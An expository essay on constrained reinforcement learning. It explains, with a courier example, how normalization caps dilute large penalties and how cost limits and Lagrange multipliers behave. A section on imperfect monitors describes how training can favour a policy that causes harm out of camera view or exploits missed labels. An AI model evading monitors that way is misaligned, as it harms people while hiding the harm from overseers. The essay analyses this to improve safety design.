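# Constrained and risk-sensitive reinforcement learning as an alternative to maximal penalties

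## Why very large penalties get lost in training

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more numerical reward. A designer who wants the agent to avoid a rare and severe outcome usually gives that outcome a large negative reward, or penalty. Constrained reinforcement learning instead measures harm separately from reward and sets a limit on it. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning can leave the harm in the reward but gives the worst outcomes more weight than an ordinary average would. Part of the case for both methods is that training software often shrinks a large penalty before it can change what the agent does.

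Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) give the standard vocabulary in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The *return* is the reward the agent collects from a given moment to the end of the episode, sometimes with later rewards discounted. A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, which assigns a probability to each action given what the agent has observed. The *value* of a situation is the average return to expect from it. A *policy gradient* method runs the policy, records the returns, and adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions with high returns more probable. Raw returns are noisy, so most methods first subtract an estimate of the value, supplied by a learned model called the *critic*. The difference is the *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse things went than expected.

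In these methods, a penalty affects the policy only through the advantage. If something between the reward and the advantage shrinks the penalty, its original size no longer matters.

### A courier with two routes

Suppose an agent chooses routes for a courier. The fast route earns a reward of 10 per episode and ends in a severe accident with probability 0.01. The careful route earns 8 and never ends in an accident. The designer will accept at most 0.001 accidents per episode. With no penalty for accidents, the agent learns to take the fast route and causes ten times as many accidents as the designer allows.

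Let M be the reward that the designer subtracts for an accident. The fast route now earns 10 − 0.01M on average and the careful route still earns 8, so the fast route stops paying only when M exceeds 2/0.01 = 200. That is a manageable number, but it grows as the accident becomes rarer. At one accident in a million episodes, M must exceed 2/0.000001 = 2,000,000, which is 200,000 times the reward for an ordinary trip. (The fast route would by then satisfy a limit of 0.001. A designer needs the two million only if the accident is bad enough to rule out even at that rate.)

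The economist Gary Becker made the same calculation about crime in his 1968 paper *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach*. Becker assumed that offenders weigh their gain against their expected loss, which is roughly the chance of being caught times the fine. Catching people is expensive, while raising a fine costs the state very little, so the state has an incentive to check rarely and set high fines. In the courier example, if a monitor notices only one accident in ten, the designer has to raise M from 200 to 2,000 to keep the expected penalty the same.

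Taken to its limit, this reasoning leads to a *maximal penalty*, a negative reward set as large as possible so that it still deters an outcome that rarely happens or is rarely detected. Just as a legal fine is limited by what the offender can pay, a penalty's effect in training is limited by a *normalization cap*, the upper bound created by clipping or rescaling rewards, advantages or gradients.

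### Clipping the reward

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) describes how DQN, the deep Q-network that learned to play Atari video games in 2015, clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1 so that it could use the same training parameters for games with very different scoring scales. A point in Pong is worth 1 and eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600, but after clipping both counted as 1. The agent therefore maximized how often it scored, regardless of how much. This worked well on most Atari games, though the paper points out that clipping changes the objective and sometimes produces qualitatively different behaviour. In Bowling, for example, *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Thangarajah, 2021) notes that clipping makes a strike look no better than knocking down a single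 pin.

The effect of clipping on the courier depends on how the reward arrives. If the fast route's 10 comes as ten parcels worth 1 each, and the careful route's 8 as eight such parcels, clipping leaves those rewards unchanged but turns −M into −1. The fast route then averages 10 − 0.01 = 9.99 against the careful route's 8, whether M is 200 or two million, so no penalty, however large, can make the agent choose the careful route.

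Now suppose the agent receives its whole reward at the end of each episode. Clipping turns both 10 and 8 into 1, and an episode with an accident into −1. The fast route then averages 0.98 and the careful route 1, so the agent chooses the careful route. This choice has little to do with the size of M. A penalty of 11 gives exactly the same result as a penalty of two million, and the agent would still take the careful route if the fast one earned 1,000. The designer can no longer specify how bad an accident is compared with a late parcel.

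### Dividing by a running scale

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed replacing clipping with Pop-Art, a method that normalizes the critic's training targets, which are the returns the critic should have predicted. Pop-Art keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of these targets, and trains the network on (Y − μ)/σ instead of the raw target Y. Whenever μ and σ change, it also adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions in original units stay the same.

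Whatever the data, this normalization keeps every target between −√((1−β)/β) and +√((1−β)/β), where β is the step size of the running averages. For example, a single enormous target at distance D from the old mean moves the mean towards it by βD, which leaves a gap of (1−β)D. The target also enters the variance, so the new variance is at least β(1−β)D². Dividing the gap by the square root of that variance cancels D. With β = 0.0001, the example that van Hasselt and colleagues give, every normalized target lies between −100 and 100.

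Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, arrive at a similar division by another path. They divide the critic's errors by a scale σ computed as

σ² = V[R] + V[γ] · E[G²]

where V stands for variance and E for the average, R is the reward, G the return, and γ the discount factor, which varies because it drops to zero when an episode ends. They estimate these quantities from all the data that the agent has ever seen. One huge penalty raises R's variance and G's average square together, so once M dominates the data, σ grows in proportion to M.

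Unlike clipping, both methods preserve values in their original units, so a critic with enough data can still learn that the fast route is worth 10 − 0.01M, and the ranking of the routes doesn't change. Both limit the size of a single learning signal by shrinking everything else. Suppose M is 2,000,000 and the courier always takes the fast route. The returns then have a standard deviation of about 199,000. An accident is 9.95 standard deviations below the mean, as it would be if M were 20,000,000. The difference between earning 10 and earning 8 is only 0.00001 of a standard deviation.

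### Standardizing within a group

Much current training of language models drops the critic and instead compares each answer's reward with the rewards of a group of samples. The dominant critic-free method for fine-tuning language models is still Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), according to *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026). For each prompt, the model produces G answers, and a program or another model gives each one a reward. GRPO computes an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation*, the manual of a widely used training library, lists this division within each group as the default setting. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes a group size of 8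 or 16 as conventional.

A group of G samples might all earn the same reward r except for one, which also incurs the penalty M and earns r − M.

1. The mean is r − M/G.
2. The penalized sample lies M(G−1)/G below the mean. Each of the others lies M/G above it.
3. The variance is the average of the squared distances, which comes to M²(G−1)/G². The standard deviation is therefore M√(G−1)/G.
4. Dividing the penalized sample's distance by the standard deviation gives −√(G−1). The other samples each get 1/√(G−1).

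The scores no longer depend on M. For G = 8, the penalized sample scores −2.65 and each of the others 0.38. For G = 16, the penalized sample scores −3.87. No pattern of rewards can produce a more extreme score in groups of those sizes. Some software divides by G − 1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does in a closely related derivation, and the penalized sample's score for G = 8 is then −2.47. With only two samples, the scores depend only on the sign of the difference between their rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes.

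A bounded score might still be enough to make the courier careful. If the policy is undecided between the routes, a group of eight episodes might have four on each. In 96% of such groups there is no accident, and the rewards are four 10s and four 8s. Their standard deviation is 1, so every fast episode scores +1 and every careful episode −1. Nearly all the other groups have one accident, and with a large M their fast episodes average −0.38 and their careful ones +0.38. The table weights these cases by frequency and compares the result with the difference in expected reward that the designer intended.

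| Penalty M | Fast minus careful, expected reward | Fast minus careful, average standardized score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 | 1.90 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.89 |
| 2,000 | −18 | 1.89 |
| 2,000,000 | −19,998 | 1.89 |

A positive number pushes the policy towards the fast route. Under the designer's reward, the careful route is far better at M = 2,000, yet the standardized update still favours the fast one by the same margin as at M = 200. Other mixtures of the two routes within the group give the same sign. The division gives rewards in every accident-free group the same spread as rewards in a group with a catastrophe, even though rewards in an accident-free group differ by only 2 points. Accident-free groups are about 24 times as common, so they determine the direction of the update. With a half-and-half group and a very large M, the update would favour the careful route only if the accident rate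 exceeded about one in four.

Experimental evidence that the coefficient cancels in practice comes from the opposite case, a small bonus that the division inflated. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language-model agents on household tasks in a text environment and gave them a small extra reward for predicting their next observation. In groups where every attempt failed, this bonus was almost the only thing that differed between samples. When Wang varied its coefficient over a tenfold range, the largest advantages were 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, with no trend, and in all three runs the agents ended up predicting well but almost never completing a task. Removing only the division by the standard deviation returned performance to the level of training without the bonus. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher and concerns bonuses, but the algebra is the same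 for a penalty.

Wang's numbers also show that the ceiling depends on the implementation. With the G − 1 form of the standard deviation, the largest possible score among n pooled values is (n−1)/√n. That is 1.5 if the software pools four episodes, but about 14 if it pools 200 individual steps from those episodes, as Wang's did. A designer can therefore raise the ceiling by pooling more samples, but not by raising M.

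The same loss of scale appears in other work on language models. *GDPO* (2026) gives the example of two groups, one with rewards 0 and 2 and the other with rewards 0 and 1, that receive identical advantages. *MDP-GRPO* (2026), which studies models that must follow several instructions at once, notes that subtracting the mean can give a group that breaks every constraint the same advantages as a group that breaks none. If all eight couriers crash and receive the same penalty, each gets an advantage of zero. The division can affect what a model learns as well as how fast it learns. In *AlphaBet* (2026), a forecasting experiment, training runs that differed only in this division ended with about the same share of correct top answers. But the runs that kept it reported worse probabilities, which is a concern for a designer worried about a small probability of something terrible.

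### Leaving the penalty unscaled

The obvious remedy is to turn off the division. One variant, Dr. GRPO, only subtracts the mean, and Bay and Yearick show that for right-or-wrong rewards this restores the plain success rate as the objective. In the courier's half-and-half group, the average push becomes 2 − 0.01M, as the designer intended. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of another common training library, explains how to disable the scaling and warns that the size of each update will then depend directly on the raw scale of the rewards.

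That dependence is why engineers introduced clipping and rescaling. Van Hasselt and colleagues worked out that in a critic with several layers, the error and the top layer's weights both grow with the size of the targets. The update to the lower layers multiplies the two, so doubling the targets quadruples that update. By that rule, targets 200,000 times as large as an ordinary reward would mean updates about 40 billion times as large. An update that large can make the network's predictions useless. Schaul and colleagues warn from experience that when a reward is much larger than any before it, the software must include it in the scale before the next update, or that update can be enormous.

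Hessel and colleagues tested sensitivity to reward scale on a toy problem with nine positions in a row. They multiplied all rewards by a constant and measured how well a simple actor-critic agent (a policy trained together with a critic) performed after 5,000 steps, over 20 repetitions. Performance fell quickly once the constant was much larger or much smaller than 1. The same agent with Pop-Art performed better over several orders of magnitude. They note that adjusting the learning rate could also have worked in such a small problem. That adjustment helps when all rewards grow together, but much less when there is one giant penalty among ordinary rewards, because a learning rate low enough for a penalty of two million is far too low to learn the difference between rewards of 10 and 8.

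Dann and Thangarajah studied tasks that combine large and small rewards. Their game, Ponglantis, starts as Pong and switches to Atlantis once the player has scored 10 points. Rewards in Atlantis are about 1,000 times larger. An agent with Pop-Art made no meaningful progress beyond the Pong phase. Dann and Thangarajah think it likely that the first large rewards made Pop-Art divide everything by a large factor, which left the signals the agent needed to keep winning at Pong too weak. An agent that compressed its targets with a function close to a square root made some progress in Atlantis. In a harsher version of Pong, where the reward doubled with every point the player scored, both agents essentially failed.

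None of these experiments used a rare and very large penalty, so they are evidence against one only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because the calculations depend on a target's magnitude, not its sign. But an agent meets the reward constantly once it has reached Atlantis, whereas it might meet an accident once in a hundred episodes, and the damage an isolated penalty does to training may be easier to repair.

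Other parts of training also tend to limit the effect of a large penalty, so removing one limit may leave others in place. Most training code caps the length of the gradient, the combined update direction. When one enormous penalty pushes a batch's gradient over the cap, the code scales down the whole gradient, shrinking the contribution of the ordinary samples along with that of the penalty. Popular optimizers such as Adam also divide each parameter's step by a running measure of its recent gradients, which, as Hessel and colleagues note, provides some invariance to reward scale.

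### Counting harm separately

All of these difficulties start from the decision to express two different things, a late parcel and a severe accident, in one number. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) keeps them apart. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward. A CMDP adds a *cost*, a second signal that counts harm, and a *cost limit* d, the most of it that the designer allows. In the form that Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, give, the problem is to choose a policy π so as to

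maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where R is the total reward of an episode under π, C is its total cost, and E is the average over episodes. With several kinds of harm there are several costs, each with its own limit. A policy that meets every limit is *feasible*. A constraint is *binding* if the agent would behave differently without it.

For the courier, let the cost be 1 in an episode with an accident and 0 otherwise, and set d = 0.001. Always taking the fast route has an average cost of 0.01 and is not feasible. Always taking the careful route is feasible and earns 8. The best policy under this definition takes the fast route in one episode out of ten, which brings the average cost exactly to the limit, and earns 8.2 on average. The constraint is binding, since without it the agent would take the fast route every time.

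This problem does not include the penalty M. The designer specifies how many accidents are acceptable, and no longer has to find a penalty large enough to discourage accidents. Each accident is recorded as a 1, which does not need to be clipped.

That states the problem but doesn't solve it, because the algorithm still has to turn the limit into updates to the policy's parameters. The most common device is a Lagrange multiplier λ, the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost, which the algorithm raises while the policy exceeds the limit. Other algorithms restrict each policy update directly. Risk-sensitive methods change the objective, for instance to the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction of outcomes. All of these methods still learn from sampled episodes, mostly with the same optimizers and often with the same normalization. The question is therefore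 whether moving harm out of the reward and into a constraint or risk measure avoids the cap, or whether the cap returns as an upper bound on λ, a rescaled cost, or a batch of episodes without accidents.

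## Deciding what to limit and where to set the limit

In the courier's constrained problem, each accident counts as 1 and the limit is 0.001 accidents per episode. The designer has to choose both numbers and decide whether the limit applies to the average over episodes, to the share of episodes with an accident, or to every episode separately. Algorithms enforce the limit they are given, so better training can't fix a badly chosen one.

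### The case for separating harm from reward

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed constraints as the standard way to state safety requirements in reinforcement learning. They also released Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks with separate signals for reward and cost.

Their main reason is that a designer cannot tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too severe. The courier's fast route stops being the better choice at M = 200, but if its reward were 20 instead of 10, M would have to exceed 12/0.01 = 1,200 to make the courier avoid it. A limit of 0.001 accidents per episode allows the same accident rate in both cases.

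Ray and colleagues add that safety usually has a saturation point, beyond which reducing harm no longer makes a system usefully safer. A limit can be set at that point, whereas a penalty still lowers the reward for harm below it. They also argue that, like penalties, methods that apply a risk measure to a single reward mix task performance with safety.

Ray and colleagues also object that a fixed penalty can eventually produce a safe policy but still allow many accidents during training. A constraint doesn't prevent those accidents by itself either. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) points out that most algorithms for limits on average cost aim to meet the limit only once training has converged. Ray and colleagues concede that standard methods which neither store past experience nor model their surroundings have to keep experiencing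 unsafe events to learn about them.

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) measured how hard it is to find good penalties. With video-game characters in mind, they trained agents to reach a goal in a simulated arena under up to three added requirements: keep a marker in view 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. Each requirement had its own penalty, and they tried seven values for each, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. They trained one agent for every combination of values and evaluated it over 1,000 episodes.

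With only the marker requirement, all seven penalties produced agents that met it, and many of those agents also reached the goal well. With both the marker and lava requirements, 2 of the 49 runs produced a policy that met both and performed well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 runs did.

The search shows how quickly trial and error becomes impractical when every penalty has to suit all the others. Suitable penalties may still exist, since the search tried only seven values per requirement and a finer or cleverer one might have found some. The requirements also concern things that happen all the time, unlike the courier's accident.

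Constraints did not make the problem easy either. Roy and colleagues imposed five requirements as constraints and normalized the multipliers to keep the updates bounded, but the agent met all five without ever learning to reach its goal. It succeeded only after they added a constraint that it reach the goal in 99% of episodes.

### Someone still has to choose the limit

Choosing d, like choosing M, means deciding how much reward to give up for fewer accidents, which is the obvious objection to Ray and colleagues. They describe d as a "human-selected hyperparameter", and users of Safety Gym, which reports costs, must set the limit themselves. If the courier's designer raises d from 0.001 to 0.002, the agent can take the fast route in one in five episodes instead of one in ten, and its average reward rises from 8.2 to 8.4.

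I think the reply is right about the value judgement and wrong to treat the two choices as equally hard.

To set the penalty M, a designer needs to know the reward of each route, the chance of an accident on each, and how the training code handles large numbers. The designer sets the limit d by deciding how many accidents are tolerable. People can debate that number without knowing anything about the reward, and a test can later check whether the agent stays within it.

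One criticism of constraints is that they only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. A designer who forgets to list some kind of harm gets an agent that causes it. Ray and colleagues reply that researchers can learn cost functions from human judgements, just as they learn rewards, and that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. They offer the second point as a conjecture, and it doesn't help with harms that nobody thought of.

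### What counts as one unit

By default, Safety Gym charges a cost of 1 for every time step in which the robot does something unsafe. A robot that stays inside one hazard for 50 steps therefore incurs the same cost as one that enters 50 hazards for one step each. Ray and colleagues also combined all kinds of harm into one signal in their experiments, so knocking a vase counted as much as hitting a moving object. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym, kept costs for touching pillars, entering hazards and displacing vases, and added tasks in which the cost is the robot's speed, which varies by degree.

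Recording only whether an incident happened can hide how severe it was. Suppose the courier's designer also includes scraped bumpers, counts each scrape and each severe accident as one incident, and allows 0.1 incidents per episode. An agent that always takes the fast route has 0.01 severe accidents per episode, ten times what the designer wanted, but still meets the limit if it has no more than 9 scrapes in 100 episodes.

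The designer could instead assign a cost of 1,000 to a severe accident and 1 to a scrape, and limit the average cost to 1 per episode. The limit would allow one severe accident per 1,000 episodes, one scrape per episode, or a mixture of the two, and the agent will choose whichever gives the most reward. The designer then has to justify the figure of 1,000, much as they had to justify M, and the learned model of future cost has to fit targets of very different sizes. Using two separate costs, each with its own limit, removes the need to weigh scrapes against severe accidents, though satisfying several constraints at once can be difficult, as the arena experiments showed.

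Roy and colleagues recommend yes-or-no costs because they make the limit easier to interpret. With an arbitrary cost function, a designer may have no idea whether 5 or 500 is a reasonable limit. They cite earlier researchers who first had to train an agent without constraints just to see what costs were typical. If the cost is 1 whenever a behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, its expected discounted total is

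E[Σ γᵗ C] = Z × Pr(behaviour), with Z = Σ γᵗ

where Pr is the probability of seeing the behaviour at a time step drawn from the agent's experience, with earlier steps weighted more heavily if γ is below 1. Dividing both sides of the constraint by Z turns the limit into a desired frequency between 0 and 1. In practice they simply averaged the cost over all the steps in a batch. Their limits in the arena were 0.01 for standing in lava, 0.10 for looking away from the marker and 0.40 for being off the ground.

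These frequencies are per time step, which matters a great deal for a severe accident. If a courier's trip lasts 1,000 steps and an accident occupies one of them, a limit of 0.001 accidents per trip is 0.000001 per step. A designer who entered 0.001 as the frequency per step would allow an average of one accident per trip.

### Average cost, any violation, or every episode

Even with the same unit, the same number can mean very different requirements, depending on the form of the constraint. Wachi and colleagues compare seven forms, and four are enough to show the main differences. Here C is the total cost of an episode and δ is an allowed probability.

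| What the designer limits | Condition | What the agent may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ d | Cause a great deal of harm in a few episodes if the rest are safe |
| Probability of any violation | P(C > 0) ≤ δ | Cause more harm in an episode that already contains a violation |
| Cost in every episode | P(C ≤ d) = 1 | Use the full allowance every time |
| Cost at every step | Each step's cost ≤ d, with probability 1 | Cause a small harm at every step |

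An average can be the wrong thing to limit. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that has to reach a charger using less energy than its battery holds. If the car met that limit only on average, it could often run flat on the way.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a small decision problem to compare limiting damage in every episode with limiting average damage. Each time the agent goes left, it gains one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, and going right stops both. Under a limit of 5 units in every episode, the best policy goes left exactly five times. Under a limit of c on average damage, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability c/(1+c) at each turn. For c = 5, this policy causes no damage in about 17% of episodes and at least 20 units in about 2.6%. Both policies earn 5 units of reward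 and cause 5 units of damage on average, so a limit on average damage allows either one.

Limiting the probability of any violation deals with the number of bad episodes directly, but algorithms find it harder to handle because the probability isn't a sum of costs over time. Wachi and colleagues describe a common substitute, which is to limit the expected number of violations. An episode with at least one violation adds 1 to the count of bad episodes and at least 1 to the count of violations, so

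P(at least one violation) ≤ E[number of violations].

Keeping the right-hand side below 0.001 therefore guarantees that at most one episode in 1,000 contains a violation. This limit can be much stricter than necessary. If violations come in runs of 50 steps, it allows a violation in only one episode in 50,000.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the probability of entering an unsafe state through a constraint on expected cost. For an episode with T + 1 states, it assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T+1) to each safe one, then requires the expected total to be at most zero. The expected total equals the expected number of unsafe states minus δ, so the constraint implies that the probability of any unsafe state is at most δ. A policy can satisfy that probability limit and still violate the cost constraint.

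The guarantee is exact only if costs late in an episode count as much as early ones. Many algorithms discount future costs, as they do future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, an accident 500 steps into an episode counts as 0.0066 of an accident. A designer who sets the limit at 0.001 discounted accidents could accept a policy that causes accidents at many times the intended rate, if nearly all of them happen late. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* compensates by tightening the limit.

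Averaging over time causes a similar problem. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) observes that being safe often enough on average across time steps is necessary but not sufficient for being safe throughout an episode. If each of 1,000 steps independently has a 0.1% chance of a violation, 63% of episodes contain at least one.

The strictest option is to limit the cost of every episode. Wachi and colleagues describe one way to enforce this, which is to track a remaining budget that starts at d and shrinks with every cost. The episode stays within its limit as long as no new cost exceeds the remaining budget. They note that such requirements usually produce safer behaviour and lower reward. For the courier, any limit below 1 rules out the fast route, because any trip on it might end in an accident. The average reward then falls from 8.2 to 8. Limits on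 a quantile or on the CVaR of cost lie between this requirement and a limit on the average.

### Benchmark limits and limits on catastrophes

Ray and colleagues set d = 25 in all their constrained experiments. Their episodes last 1,000 steps, so an agent can spend 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe and still satisfy the constraint. That may be sensible for a robot that brushes against simulated vases, but the courier's limit of 0.001 accidents per episode is 25,000 times lower. If a severe accident happens at most once per episode, the count could never reach 25, so the constraint would not bind and the agent would take the fast route every time.

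Rare violations also give an algorithm less to learn from. For most of their robots, Ray and colleagues collected 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, for each update. An agent exactly at their limit of d = 25 produces about 750 units of cost in such a batch. A courier exactly at its limit averages 0.03 accidents in 30 episodes, so nearly every batch contains none. Good results at d = 25 are therefore weak evidence that an algorithm can enforce a limit on catastrophes.

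Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that the limit should be zero where any violation would be catastrophic. In their view, no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, and setting a limit such as 25 confuses the statement of the problem with a setting that researchers tune to make training work. A limit of zero also makes most of the choice between forms of limit unnecessary, because costs can't be negative, so if the average is zero, the probability of any cost is zero too.

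They also tested established algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the limit raised from 0 to 15 units. On the easier tasks, the agents became significantly less safe, in line with the new limit, but didn't earn much more reward. On the harder tasks, rewards rose modestly and the agents became clearly less safe.

But aiming for zero violations did not eliminate them. On a difficult task in which a simulated car must reach a series of goals, Wagner and colleagues' method completed 66% of episodes without a violation. Its average cost was 18, which would have met the benchmark limit of 25, but all of that cost came from the remaining third of episodes, which averaged about 53 each. The method with the most violation-free episodes on that task reached 89%, but its average reward was negative.

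A zero limit also requires a perfectly safe policy to exist. The courier in the example has one, but a real courier risks an accident on any road. If every route carries some risk, no policy is feasible at d = 0, and the designer must again decide how much risk to accept.

### When the monitor misses accidents

So far, the recorded cost has matched the actual harm. Now suppose that the monitor records only 10% of accidents. The fast route still ends in an accident in 1% of episodes, but its recorded rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. That is exactly the limit, so an agent that always takes the fast route satisfies the constraint even though it causes ten times as many accidents as the designer allows.

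If the monitor detects only one accident in ten, the designer has to limit recorded accidents to 0.0001 per episode to keep actual accidents at 0.001. The agent can then take the fast route in one episode out of ten, as intended. Counting each recorded accident as 10 and leaving the limit at 0.001 would have the same effect. In general, if the monitor detects a fraction q of accidents and the limit on actual accidents is d, the limit on recorded accidents should be q × d.

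This is the same correction that raised M from 200 to 2,000, so a constraint does not remove the need to know the detection rate. If the designer assumes a rate of 10% and the true figure is 5%, a recorded limit of 0.0001 permits 0.002 actual accidents per episode. If the true figure is 1%, the fast route meets the limit again. The designer can't find the mistake in the training records, because an unrecorded accident looks like a safe trip there. Finding it requires an independent check, such as a thorough inspection of a random sample of vehicles.

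Even an accurate detection rate can become inaccurate as the agent learns. If cameras cover only some streets, a policy that has its accidents elsewhere has a lower recorded cost but causes just as much harm. Training will favour that policy whenever avoiding the cameras sacrifices less reward than driving carefully. Systems that learn the constraint from examples have the same weakness. In *TraCeS* (2025), the agent is given neither the cost nor the limit, only occasional yes-or-no labels for whether an episode stayed within the constraint. If the person or program labelling the episodes misses a violation, the agent learns from it as an example of safe behaviour.

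False alarms cause the opposite problem. If the monitor wrongly reports an accident in one trip out of 1,000, the careful route has a recorded rate of 0.001, which is ten times the corrected limit, so no policy the courier could follow would meet it. The designer must also estimate the false-alarm rate and raise the limit to allow for it.

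## Turning the limit into a price: the Lagrangian method

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms increase a single quantity, the expected reward. The Lagrangian method lets them also handle a cost limit by turning it into a price, the Lagrange multiplier λ.

### The two updates

The method combines reward and cost in one expression, the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

Here J_R(π) and J_C(π) are the average total reward and cost of an episode under the policy π, d is the cost limit, and λ is never negative. A policy loses λ for each unit its average cost is above the limit and gains λ for each unit it is below.

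Training alternates between two steps. The policy step keeps λ fixed and improves the policy. As Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a combined reward, which here is r − λc at every time step, so any standard algorithm can do it. With a policy gradient, the step is

θ ← θ + η_θ ∇_θ L(π_θ, λ)

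where θ stands for the policy's parameters, ∇_θ L for the direction in parameter space that raises L fastest, and η_θ for the step size. The second step adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d))

The algorithm estimates J_C(π) from recent episodes. The step size η controls how quickly the price reacts. While the agent exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and the price rises. When the agent is below the limit, the price falls, but the max stops it at zero because a negative price would reward accidents. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the same pair of updates for a benefit that must stay above a threshold, which reverses some of the signs.

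### The courier's price

Let p be the share of trips on which the courier takes the fast route. The average reward is 8 + 2p and the average cost is 0.01p, so

L = 8 + 0.001λ + p (2 − 0.01λ)

Only the last term depends on the policy. The courier maximizes L by always taking the fast route when λ is below 200 and never taking it when λ is above 200. The maximum L is therefore 10 − 0.009λ up to λ = 200 and 8 + 0.001λ above it. This maximum is lowest at λ* = 200, where it equals 8.2. The best feasible policy, which takes the fast route on 10% of trips, has the same average reward.

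Suppose η is 1,000, the algorithm knows the average cost exactly, and it finds the best policy for each price before changing the price again. The price λ starts at 0, so the courier always takes the fast route and the price rises by 1,000 × 0.009 = 9 per update. After 23 updates it reaches 207 and the courier switches to the careful route. The price then falls by 1 per update until it drops below 200, when the courier takes the fast route for one update and the price rises by 9. From then on, the courier takes the fast route in one of every ten updates.

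The value λ* = 200 is also the value of M at which the fast route stopped being the better choice when the designer simply subtracted a penalty. The two must agree because the policy step subtracts λ for an accident, just as the original design subtracted M. **The Lagrangian method finds the smallest penalty that deters the agent from the fast route, but doesn't reduce it.** If the fast route caused one accident in a million trips and the designer allowed one in ten million, λ* would be 2,000,000. At the same η, λ would also need 100 million times as many updates to reach λ*, because it would have to increase 10,000 times as much and each update would be 10,000 times smaller. A larger η reduces the number of updates but can make λ overshoot and oscillate. Because the agent still trains on r − λc, clipping or rescaling that weakens a large M can weaken a large λ too.

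What the designer gains is not having to calculate the number. If a route's reward changes, the price adjusts without anyone intervening.

### What the price measures

Let v(d) be the highest average reward that any policy can achieve within the limit d. For the courier, v(d) = 8 + 200d until d reaches 0.01. Beyond that, the limit no longer binds and v stays at 10. The slope below 0.01 is 200, which equals λ*. The multiplier is the rate at which loosening the limit would raise the best achievable reward, which economists call a shadow price.

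Ding and colleagues prove the general result that no policy that uses τ more cost than the limit allows can exceed the best feasible policy's reward by more than λ*τ. They also use the fact that v is concave, so each further unit of allowed cost adds no more reward than the one before. As the limit tightens, λ* can therefore only stay the same or rise.

Suppose the courier also has a middle route that earns 9 and ends in an accident with probability 0.002. Up to a limit of 0.002, the best policy mixes the careful and middle routes, and expected reward rises by 1/0.002 = 500 per unit of allowed cost. For looser limits, it mixes the middle and fast routes, and expected reward rises by 1/0.008 = 125 per unit. At the courier's limit of 0.001, λ* is therefore now 500. A designer who had compared only the fast and careful routes, and set M to 250 for safety, would get a courier that always takes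 the middle route and has accidents at twice the permitted rate.

### How high the price can go

The standard upper bound on λ* assumes that some policy meets the limit with room to spare, which mathematicians call *Slater's condition*. Call that policy π̄ and suppose its average cost is at most d − ξ, where ξ is greater than zero. Then

λ* ≤ (J_R* − J_R(π̄)) / ξ

where J_R* is the reward of the best feasible policy. In Ding and colleagues' proof, the idea is to score π̄ at the price λ*. It earns its own reward plus a credit of at least λ*ξ for unused allowance. At that price no policy can score more than J_R*, so J_R(π̄) + λ*ξ ≤ J_R*, and rearranging gives the bound.

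The careful route is such a policy for the courier, with ξ = 0.001. The bound is (8.2 − 8)/0.001 = 200, which equals λ*. The designer doesn't know J_R* before training, but can replace the difference in rewards with its largest possible value. If the designer knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 10, the bound becomes 10/0.001 = 10,000.

A bound of this kind lets an algorithm cap the multiplier λ without preventing it from reaching λ*. A cap chosen for convenience might be too low. Ding and colleagues keep λ below twice the cruder bound, which would be 20,000 for the courier.

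Their guarantee for the whole algorithm is much less useful for rare accidents. For small problems with exact gradients, they show that the average violation over T updates is at most (2/ξ + 4ξ)/((1−γ)²√T), where γ is the discount factor. A strict limit comes with a small ξ, which makes this guarantee very weak. If each courier trip is a single decision (γ = 0) and rewards are rescaled to between 0 and 1, bringing the bound down to 0.001 takes about 4 trillion updates. That is the worst case, and training may need far fewer.

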